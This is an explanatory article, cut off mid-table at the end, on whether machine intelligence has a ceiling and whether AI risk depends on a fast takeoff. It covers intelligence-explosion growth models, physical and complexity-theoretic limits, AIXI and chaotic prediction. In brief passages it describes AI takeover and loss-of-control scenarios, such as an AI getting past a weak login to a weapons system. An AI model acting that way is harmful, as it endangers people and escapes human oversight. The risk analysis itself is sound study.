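# Is there an upper limit to machine intelligence, and does AI risk depend on a fast takeoff?

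## What do "no upper limit" and "fast takeoff" claim?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked since the field began how capable machines could become and how quickly. Most of the discussion centers on two claims. The "no upper limit" claim is that machine intelligence has no limit, or none low enough to matter. The "fast takeoff" claim is that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less. Some warnings about AI depend on both claims, and critics often reject those warnings because they doubt one of them.

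Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans across most of them. Definitions of superintelligence vary in how demanding they are. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a very high standard, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A system that only equalled a human expert in every field would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

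A task's ceiling is the best performance that any system could reach on it. Its headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling.

### Where the ideas came from

The expectation that machines would overtake people is older than the argument that they would do so suddenly. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) predicted that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He pictured machines that do not die and that sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and he expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not specify how long this would take or argue that machines would design better machines.

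That step came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in a paper that later authors date to 1964, 1965 or 1966. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

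Researchers now distinguish two ideas in Good's passage, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses the term even when humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is a possible result of this loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

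In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the American AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff laid out a series of milestones, and his intervals put the arrival of self-improving AI somewhere between 1991 and 2045. He also worked out how self-improvement might affect the pace of progress, and Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in this setting.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated fast takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their debate popularized FOOM, an informal term for an extreme fast takeoff in which one system improves itself far beyond all others. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, while Hanson expected many projects to advance together and share their gains through the wider economy. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2014.

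The timescales in these works are shorter than many present-day readers assume. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that lasts "minutes, hours, or days", and Yudkowsky's 2008 premise that it would take weeks or less. A looser threshold of months includes scenarios that neither man would have called fast. Evidence against a takeoff in days is therefore only weak evidence against a takeoff in eight months.

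An intelligence explosion is also different from a fast takeoff. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress, while a fast takeoff is a rapid rise from one level of intelligence to another. If progress became ten times faster but hit a limit before AI reached superintelligence, there would have been an intelligence explosion without a fast takeoff.

### Three ways to grow

In Ord's retelling, Solomonoff starts from Moore's law, the long-running regular doubling of computing speed, and supposes that AI could supply all the labour that keeps it going. Each doubling would then also double the speed of the AI researchers, halving the wait for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These waits add up to four years, so computing speed would double an unlimited number of times within that period.

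The table sets this series beside two slower kinds of growth. All three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear: adds 0.5 a year | Exponential: doubles every two years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.86 | 40 |
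| 3.99 | 3.00 | 3.99 | 400 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

After one year the hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the three, so the levels in that year alone are a misleading guide to which will become largest.

One equation generates all three columns. Let A stand for the capability of AI, however measured, and t for time. Then

dA/dt = k × A^p

where k is a constant and the exponent p sets the kind of growth. With p = 0 the quantity gains the same amount each year, which is linear growth. With p = 1 it gains the same percentage each year, here 41%, which is exponential growth. With p above 1 the percentage itself rises as the quantity rises. This is hyperbolic growth, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The last column of the table has p = 2.

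Ord calls the exponent r, but Chan and colleagues use r for the returns to research effort, which is how strongly extra research labour raises the quality of AI software. In the standard model, where AI does all of the research, progress accelerates when their r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. Ord's example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would eventually exceed any exponential curve, but it would still be finite on every date.

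The hyperbolic equation reaches infinity, but Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models believes this will happen. Exponential growth in nature is usually the lower part of an S-shaped curve that flattens near some limit, and he expects hyperbolic growth to flatten in the same way. The model could still be a good one if growth flattens only after many factors of ten, because a hyperbola might then describe most of the growth even if it fits for only a short time.

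Fast growth does not require a self-improvement loop. Forecasters often track effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. Ten years of exponential growth at that constant rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

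An exponential rise in effective compute produces only a linear improvement in ability if each further step needs several times more compute than the last. Whether progress is linear or exponential also depends on how ability is measured, so a claim that AI progress is "only linear" or "already exponential" means little without a stated measure. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic and that the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

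A loop can run through chips, software or both. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a better AI system can be used for research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held roughly constant. It requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without growth in human labour or computing power. Such acceleration isn't enough for an explosion, because progress could speed up in this way and still take many years to reach a dramatic pace.

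### Four claims that people run together

Talk of unlimited intelligence and sudden takeoff usually mixes four claims:

1. A ceiling on machine ability exists.
2. The ceiling lies far above human ability.
3. AI would approach the ceiling quickly.
4. A catastrophe requires AI to get near the ceiling.

Each is a separate question of fact, and it is consistent to accept any one of them and reject the next.

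Few specialists deny that machine intelligence has limits. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, state that r must eventually drop below 1 because progress will run into computational and physical limits. Genewein and colleagues write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Part of the confusion comes from measures that have no maximum. Suppose a system improves from failing once in 10 tasks to once in 100, then once in 1,000. Its number of tasks per failure can keep rising forever, even though its share of tasks completed goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and can never pass 100%. Ord uses a similar pair of measures to show how a quantity could go to infinity without anything impossible happening.

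We can know that a ceiling exists without knowing how high it is. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, and an attentive child can learn to play perfectly, so no machine will ever play better than that child. Chess is also a finite game with a perfect way to play, but the best programs are much better than the best humans. We have to find out task by task whether running a company or designing a drug is more like noughts and crosses or chess.

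A high upper limit doesn't imply rapid progress towards it either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improved about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, which compounds to a factor of roughly 37 billion. Computing hardware had enormous room for improvement, but engineers took sixty years of fairly steady work to use that much of it.

The link between a rapid rise in AI capability and the point where danger begins is even weaker. Luuk describes a route to catastrophe called "disaster waiting to happen", in which a mechanism that could cause catastrophic harm already exists behind a narrow authorisation barrier. An example would be a weapons system behind one badly designed login. Someone could be certain that AI will reach the limits of the possible within a year and still think the danger begins early in that rise, when a system first becomes able to get past the login.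 Luuk adds that an agent with decisive authority or access can do great damage with little intelligence.

### The objection and its two targets

Critics commonly object that fears about AI assume, without justification, both that machine intelligence will be unlimited and that it will arrive overnight. In the weak version of this objection, they reject only the claim that it will be unlimited, which few specialists would defend. In the strong version, they accept that machines may exceed humans but argue that they won't do so by enough, or soon enough, to support the alarming scenarios.

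An advocate can use Ord's own list of limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game whose rules favour the other side, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents. AI may reach lower limits first. Silicon chips may stop improving far below what physics allows, neural networks may be far from the best use of the available computing, and training data contain little of what people do not write down. Ord also allows that the rise in machine intelligence may stall before reaching any of these limits because of flaws in the AI that starts it.

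Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction in finite systems usually slows growth long before the curve turns vertical. Luuk raises a similar doubt by listing the steps a fast catastrophe requires. Somebody must first switch on a superintelligent system. The system must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, convert that knowledge quickly into control over the world, become competent enough to cause a catastrophe, and then misuse that competence at once. If the system needs new knowledge that depends on months of physical experiments, the catastrophe can't be fast, however intelligent the system is.

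A chain of this kind holds only if every link holds. If five independent links each have a probability of 80%, the chance that all of them hold is about one in three. The links are probably not independent, though, because an AI able to acquire knowledge unusually quickly may also be good at acquiring control. Luuk also makes an exception for purely digital settings, where trial and error can run at machine speed. AI research is itself largely digital, so the exception applies to much of what is in dispute.

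Experts have not settled the question. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress and an early plateau. Even so, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

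The objection thus disputes both how high the ceiling on machine intelligence is and how fast machines will approach it. These questions need separate tests. Physics, mathematics, the study of prediction and records of how far machines have already passed people at particular tasks all bear on the ceiling, while growth models and data from inside AI companies bear on the speed. The objection could be right about one and wrong about the other. Even if it is right about both, that would remove the danger only if catastrophe requires a system near the ceiling or a sudden rise. Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion would bring forward the risks of biological attack, cyberattack and loss of control over AI, which implies that the same risks could also arrive at the ordinary pace.

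## Do physics and mathematics set a ceiling on intelligence?

Machine intelligence must have some ceiling, because any set of chips has finite memory, and only finitely many possible programs fit in it. On any scored task, at least one of those programs gets the highest score, and no rewriting of the software can beat it. That score depends on physics, which limits how much computing anyone could do, and on mathematics, which limits what any amount of computing can achieve.

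### Energy and heat

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. Thermodynamics does not let that distinction vanish for free, so it leaves the machine as heat. The minimum energy per erased bit, Landauer's limit, is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, therefore pays for a little over 3 × 10^20 erasures. A colder computer would pay less per bit, but on Earth the refrigerator would use up at least as much energy as the computer saved.

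Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short note from a research nonprofit, uses this limit to estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could get. It counts floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. An operation on two 8-bit numbers outputs one 8-bit number, so it erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, so the maximum is about 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

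The assumption of ten erasures per operation is the weakest part of this calculation. Ordinary circuits erase many more intermediate results, and a design that lost 1,000 bits per operation would have only about 4.5 orders of magnitude left. But Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle go past it. Forethought also cites an estimate that current types of chip can improve only 200-fold, so most of the 6.5 orders of magnitude would require a different technology.

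Better chips are one way to raise effective compute. Forethought makes similar estimates for two other ways, improving software and making more chips. It bases the limit on making more chips on the energy available to run them.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 5 to match the efficiency of human learning, plus 4 to 10 beyond it |
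| Chip technology | about 6 | from 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 operations per joule |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold |
| Chip production in space | about 9 more | solar collectors capture everything the sun emits, a further billionfold |

The factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Better software alone would give 12 orders of magnitude, software and chip technology together 18, and all three sources 23 on Earth or 32 with the sun's whole output. Exponential growth would still reach these limits quickly. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute, reaching the limit on Earth would take 23 years, and using the rest of the sun's energy would add only nine more.

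Forethought calls its work a "rough research note" and has limited confidence in both the method and the conclusions. Some rows of the table are also more reliable than others. Astronomers have measured the sun's output precisely, and Landauer's limit is well-established physics, but the software figure depends on guesses about brains. Forethought leaves out regulation and other human constraints, and acknowledges that progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit.

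### Checking the software estimate

For software, Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, which matches a brain performing 10^15 operations a second for about 32 years. It assumes that OpenAI will train GPT-6 with 10^29 operations, because it expects the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 to be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If one GPT-6 operation were as useful as one operation in a brain, human learning would be 100,000 times more efficient than GPT-6's training, so AI software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

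Forethought's assumption of 10^29 operations for GPT-6 is far above any training run on public record. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 1/200 of Forethought's figure. That is 500 times the estimate for human learning, a gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5. Using Grok 4's figure lowers the total for software from 9–15 orders of magnitude to 6.7–12.7, and the midpoint from 12 to 9.7.

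Version numbers have also become a poor guide to training compute. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5 (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*). Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, growing from 5 × 10^26 to 10^29 takes a little over three years, so Forethought's figure fits a model trained in about late 2028.

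The lower figure also has problems. The comparison with a brain assumes that the trained model is about as capable as an educated adult. If Grok 4 falls short of that, matching a person with present methods takes more than 5 × 10^26 operations, and the gap is wider than 2.7 orders of magnitude. Companies may also have done larger training runs without disclosing them. The gap depends just as much on the estimate for the brain. A brain that performed 10^17 operations a second would use 10^26 over the same 32 years, and Grok 4's training would have used only about five times as much.

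The other 4 to 10 orders come from reasons to think brains are far from optimal. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they learn from is of poor quality. Brains have to satisfy biological constraints, people have to pass knowledge on through language, and evolution searches blindly. These reasons are plausible, but none produces a number, and the resulting range spans a factor of a million. The correction for Grok 4 is smaller than this uncertainty. Even the low end, 6.7 orders, would multiply effective compute by five million on the same chips.

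### Mass, distance and the speed of light

Physics also limits how fast a given mass can compute, however much energy is available. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's relation between mass and energy with quantum theory, and concluded that no computer can process more than about 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of its mass. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated a similar limit of about 5 × 10^50 operations a second for a one-kilogram computer. Lloyd's computer would have to turn all its mass into energy, and he compared its interior to a thermonuclear explosion.

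A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10^13 operations per joule completes 10^16 operations a second. Lloyd's bound is about 35 orders of magnitude higher, so it doesn't help estimate what engineers could build. Neither does the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of finite size and energy can hold, and which Genewein and colleagues list among the fundamental limits.

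The speed of light already affects chip design. During one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, light travels ten centimetres. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth along the surface, and the processor ticks 200 million times in that period. If engineers surrounded the sun with computers at the Earth's distance, to use the energy in the last row of the table, a signal would need more than 16 minutes to cross the structure. Such a machine could run a huge number of fast programs side by side, but it could not respond quickly as a single mind.

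The speed-of-light limit is still loose by human standards. Nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second at best and need about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so signals could cross a computer the width of a small country as quickly as they cross a person's brain.

### Problems that no program can solve

Some mathematical problems cannot be solved with any amount of computing. The best-known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

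To prove this, suppose that a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs forever if H predicts a stop, and stops if H predicts that the program runs forever. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. Therefore no program can always give the right answer.

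A solution to the halting problem would be extremely valuable because it could settle open questions such as Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have failed to prove it since 1742. A short program can search for a counterexample and stop if it finds one. Anyone who could tell whether that program ever stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

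Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't put any particular program beyond analysis. A clever enough mathematician or machine might still settle Goldbach's conjecture. Similarly, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. A mathematician can prove such a statement by adding a new axiom, but the larger set also leaves some true statements unprovable.

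Real computers also have finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states. If it runs for more than that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But 2^1000 is about 10^301, which is far too many steps to wait for, so the practical limit for real machines is time.

### Problems that take too long

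Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the problem gets bigger. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if nobody knows a quick way to find one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to decide whether a round trip through a list of places can fit within a given distance. It is easy to add up the length of a proposed route, but the number of possible routes grows very quickly as the list gets longer. Most experts believe that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved it.

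Planning is harder still in general. In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander analysed a standard form of the problem, in which facts about the world are either true or false and each action requires some facts and changes others. He proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from the starting point to the goal is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. He also found restricted versions that a computer can solve quickly.

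The difficulty arises partly because even the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^64 − 1 moves, which would take 585 years at a billion moves a second. A child can learn the rule for finding the next move, but a superintelligence would still have to make just as many moves.

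Uncertainty can make planning impossible to solve in general. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that no program can always decide whether a plan exists that reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Their result applies when actions have random results that the planner cannot observe and the plan can be any length. If the length is capped, a computer can answer the question by trying every plan, though this may take an impractical amount of computation.

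Extra computing helps little with problems of this kind, as brute-force search shows. A computer that tests a billion combinations a second can try every combination of 46 yes-or-no choices in one day, because 2^46 is about 70 trillion. Each further choice doubles the work, so a computer a trillion times faster can handle only about 40 more choices in the same day, since 2^40 is about a trillion. All 32 orders of magnitude in Forethought's table would add about 106 choices. Lloyd's one-kilogram machine, running for the present age of the universe, could try every combination of about 227 choices.

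A quantum computer could search faster using a method that Lov Grover published in 1996, which takes roughly the square root of the number of combinations in steps. It could therefore handle twice as many choices in the same number of steps, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of choices.

In search problems, better software can help more than faster hardware. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that examines every line of play can look only about eight half-moves further ahead with a trillion times more computing. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, it reduces the number of positions examined to roughly its square root, which doubles the search depth on the same machine. Genewein and colleagues note that brute force fails in almost every domain beyond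 toy problems, including chess, and that the big gains have come from more efficient search.

### How firm are these ceilings?

Turing's theorem is proven, but many of the supposed limits on speed are conjectures. Proving that no fast method exists requires ruling out every possible algorithm. A recent journal article claimed to do this for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument "falls far short of a proof" because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

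In October 2026 AI systems appear to have broken one of the best-known conjectures of this sort. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of the problem in which a formula is a list of clauses and each clause mentions at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the time needed for the hardest 3-SAT formulas with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(εn), for some fixed ε above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that would beat this. Its running time is 2 raised to a power proportional to

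n × log log n / √(log n)

which grows slightly more slowly than n. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, the power is about 0.75n for 2^64 variables and 0.31n for 2^1024.

The saving in Anthropic's algorithm grows so slowly with the size of the formula that the method is useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with the help of Anthropic's models, calculates how large a formula must be before the method beats the best older ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, a formula with as many clauses as variables would need about 2^420 clauses, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proved, under a simplified model of running time, that a whole family of similar algorithms can't gain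 anything in the general case below about 2^6000 variables, whatever their constants.

Most of the theory built on the old hypothesis would also survive. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as refuted and replace it with a weaker one from 1990. Under the weaker hypothesis, no algorithm can solve satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), where L is the formula's length and ε is any fixed number above zero. For a formula of length one million and an ε of 0.01, the exponent L^(1−ε) is about 870,000 instead of a million. The new algorithms don't achieve a reduction of this kind for large L, and Brunner and colleagues show that many hardness results carry over with an equally small change in the exponent.

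Others describe the results more cautiously. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis, and notes that some hard network problems do not obviously become easier. Many of these problems require a solution whose parts all connect to each other. Writing that requirement as a formula in the natural way takes about n × log n variables for a network of n points, and the extra variables cancel the saving. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview from late October, reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review. Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences.

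AI systems have also produced claimed proofs of new limits. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, reports that on 23 November the two companies published separate proofs of a conjecture from 1979. The conjecture holds that some formulas are easy to define but can't be computed efficiently with ordinary arithmetic. Software can check both proofs step by step, and Anthropic's had passed an external machine check, but Root.cz found no documented full review by human mathematicians. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, and proving it would not settle that question.

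A day later, according to the same article, OpenAI claimed to have found the exact ceiling for multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), which takes up much of the computing in AI. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps for grids of n by n. OpenAI presented a method that takes about n^2.25 steps and a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. For n = 10,000, that would be a billion steps instead of a trillion if the constant factors were equal. They may not be, and the 3-SAT algorithms show that a method can be faster in theory but not at any usable size. If the proof holds up, better software will never lower that exponent, and further gains will have to come from smaller constant factors, faster chips or models that need fewer multiplications.

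### The best possible learner

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation. These show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, provided they never check the same place twice.

For example, suppose there are three closed boxes in a row, each of which may or may not hold a prize, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever the opened boxes contained, the next one has a one-half chance of holding a prize, so no order of opening is better than another. Now suppose that exactly two boxes hold prizes and that they are always next to each other. The middle box then always holds a prize, and a searcher who knows this will open it first. Intelligence helps when the world has regularities and the searcher knows or can learn them.

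These theorems rule out a mind that beats every rival at every conceivable problem, but not general intelligence, although critics sometimes use them to argue that it is impossible. The theorems average over all problems with equal weight, and nearly all of those problems are patternless random noise. The actual world has many patterns, which is why humans can do science and machines can learn from data.

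Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, two authors of the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, have worked on a theory that gives more weight to simple worlds. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

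Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. It then calculates the expected reward over all possible sequences of actions and observations up to some horizon and takes the best next action. It needs no special instruction to explore, because actions that reveal something useful already raise its expected later rewards.

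AIXI is therefore a formal upper end of the scale of intelligence, but it is still fallible. Its score is the best on average, so another agent can do better in a particular environment, and a specialised program may beat it on a narrow set of tests. AIXI also has to learn from evidence. To single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, any reasoner needs at least about 20 yes-or-no observations on average, since 2^20 is about a million. A more intelligent system can get closer to that minimum by choosing better questions, but it can't go below it.

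Nobody can build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. It would have to run every program to find out which ones match its observations. Some programs never produce the next output, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can identify them. Computable approximations exist and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the resources needed by the brute-force versions grow very rapidly with each equal step in intelligence.

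The theory has other weaknesses. AIXI treats the world as something outside itself, and its hypotheses exclude any world that contains a copy of it, because no computer can simulate AIXI. A recent extension is meant to correct this. Average performance over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one. The theory does provide a scale on which the human level has no special status. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI would stop at or near that level, at least when many systems work together, though they admit that we cannot yet tell from theory whether present methods will go beyond it.

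### Why the limits may matter less than they seem to

Most results about hard problems describe the worst case. A problem counts as hard if no fast algorithm solves every instance of it, even if the instances people care about are easy. Engineers checking computer chip designs regularly solve satisfiability problems with huge numbers of variables, because real designs have structure that a program can exploit. Genewein and colleagues also point out that solutions in practice often take far less computing than the worst-case bounds.

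Good approximations are often enough as well. Eurasia Review recounts a travelling salesman problem with 24,978 places in Sweden, for which the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. By June researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was less than 0.01% longer than the shortest possible. Proving that it was the shortest took them until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, but a delivery firm could have used the route as soon as Helsgaun found it.

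But approximation has limits too. In 3-SAT, if every clause has three different variables, values chosen by coin flips satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a slightly larger fraction for every formula. This limit would also apply to a superintelligence that had to answer in polynomial time. Brunner and colleagues confirm that a similar limit, though not the exact fraction, also follows from their weaker hypothesis.

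Humans face all these limits too. No human can solve the halting problem or find the shortest route through thousands of places by thinking, yet people still run delivery firms and break into computers. An attacker may need only one flaw in an important computer system, not a method that works on every system. We can learn little about the gap between human and machine intelligence from limits that apply equally to both. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from their list of fundamental limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, stop ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

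Sometimes, however, a mathematical limit protects the weaker side. Anyone with a cheap laptop can encrypt a file with a 256-bit key, and an attacker trying every key would have to test 2^256 of them. Even if each attempt used only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, known as Landauer's limit, the search would take about 3 × 10^56 joules, nearly three trillion times as much as the sun gives off in ten billion years. This protection assumes that no shortcut through the cipher exists, which mathematicians have not proved for the ciphers in common use. It also does not stop an intruder who steals the key or persuades its owner to hand it over.

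## How far ahead could any machine predict and plan?

How well a machine can predict depends on its computing power and on how precisely it knows the facts. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and so could predict the future with certainty. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to argue that although exact knowledge of the present might allow exact prediction, forecasts of a chaotic system from approximate knowledge soon stop being even approximately right.

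### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that a forecaster's initial error is e, that it grows by a factor g at every step, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size D. After n steps the error is e × g^n, so the forecast lasts for

n = ln(D / e) / ln(g)

steps. This number is the prediction horizon. To see one step further, the forecaster must make the initial error g times smaller. If errors double at each step, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten steps, whether the forecaster could previously see five steps ahead or five hundred. The horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of precision.

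In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger analysed a simplified game of pinball for AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI. Three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. The gaps between them, L, are 5 centimetres wide. A ball bounces between the discs without losing speed, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible.

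Suppose the player's aim is off by a small distance d. Because the disc is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface is tilted differently by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the ball's direction is off by at least 2d/R. It then travels at least L to the next disc and arrives off course by at least 2dL/R. With these sizes, 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

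When each bounce multiplies the error by five, an error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows about 244 million times in 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball aimed at the middle of a disc could miss it completely.

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| 1 nanometre | 10 |
| width of an atom | 12 |
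| 10^-17 metres | 22 |

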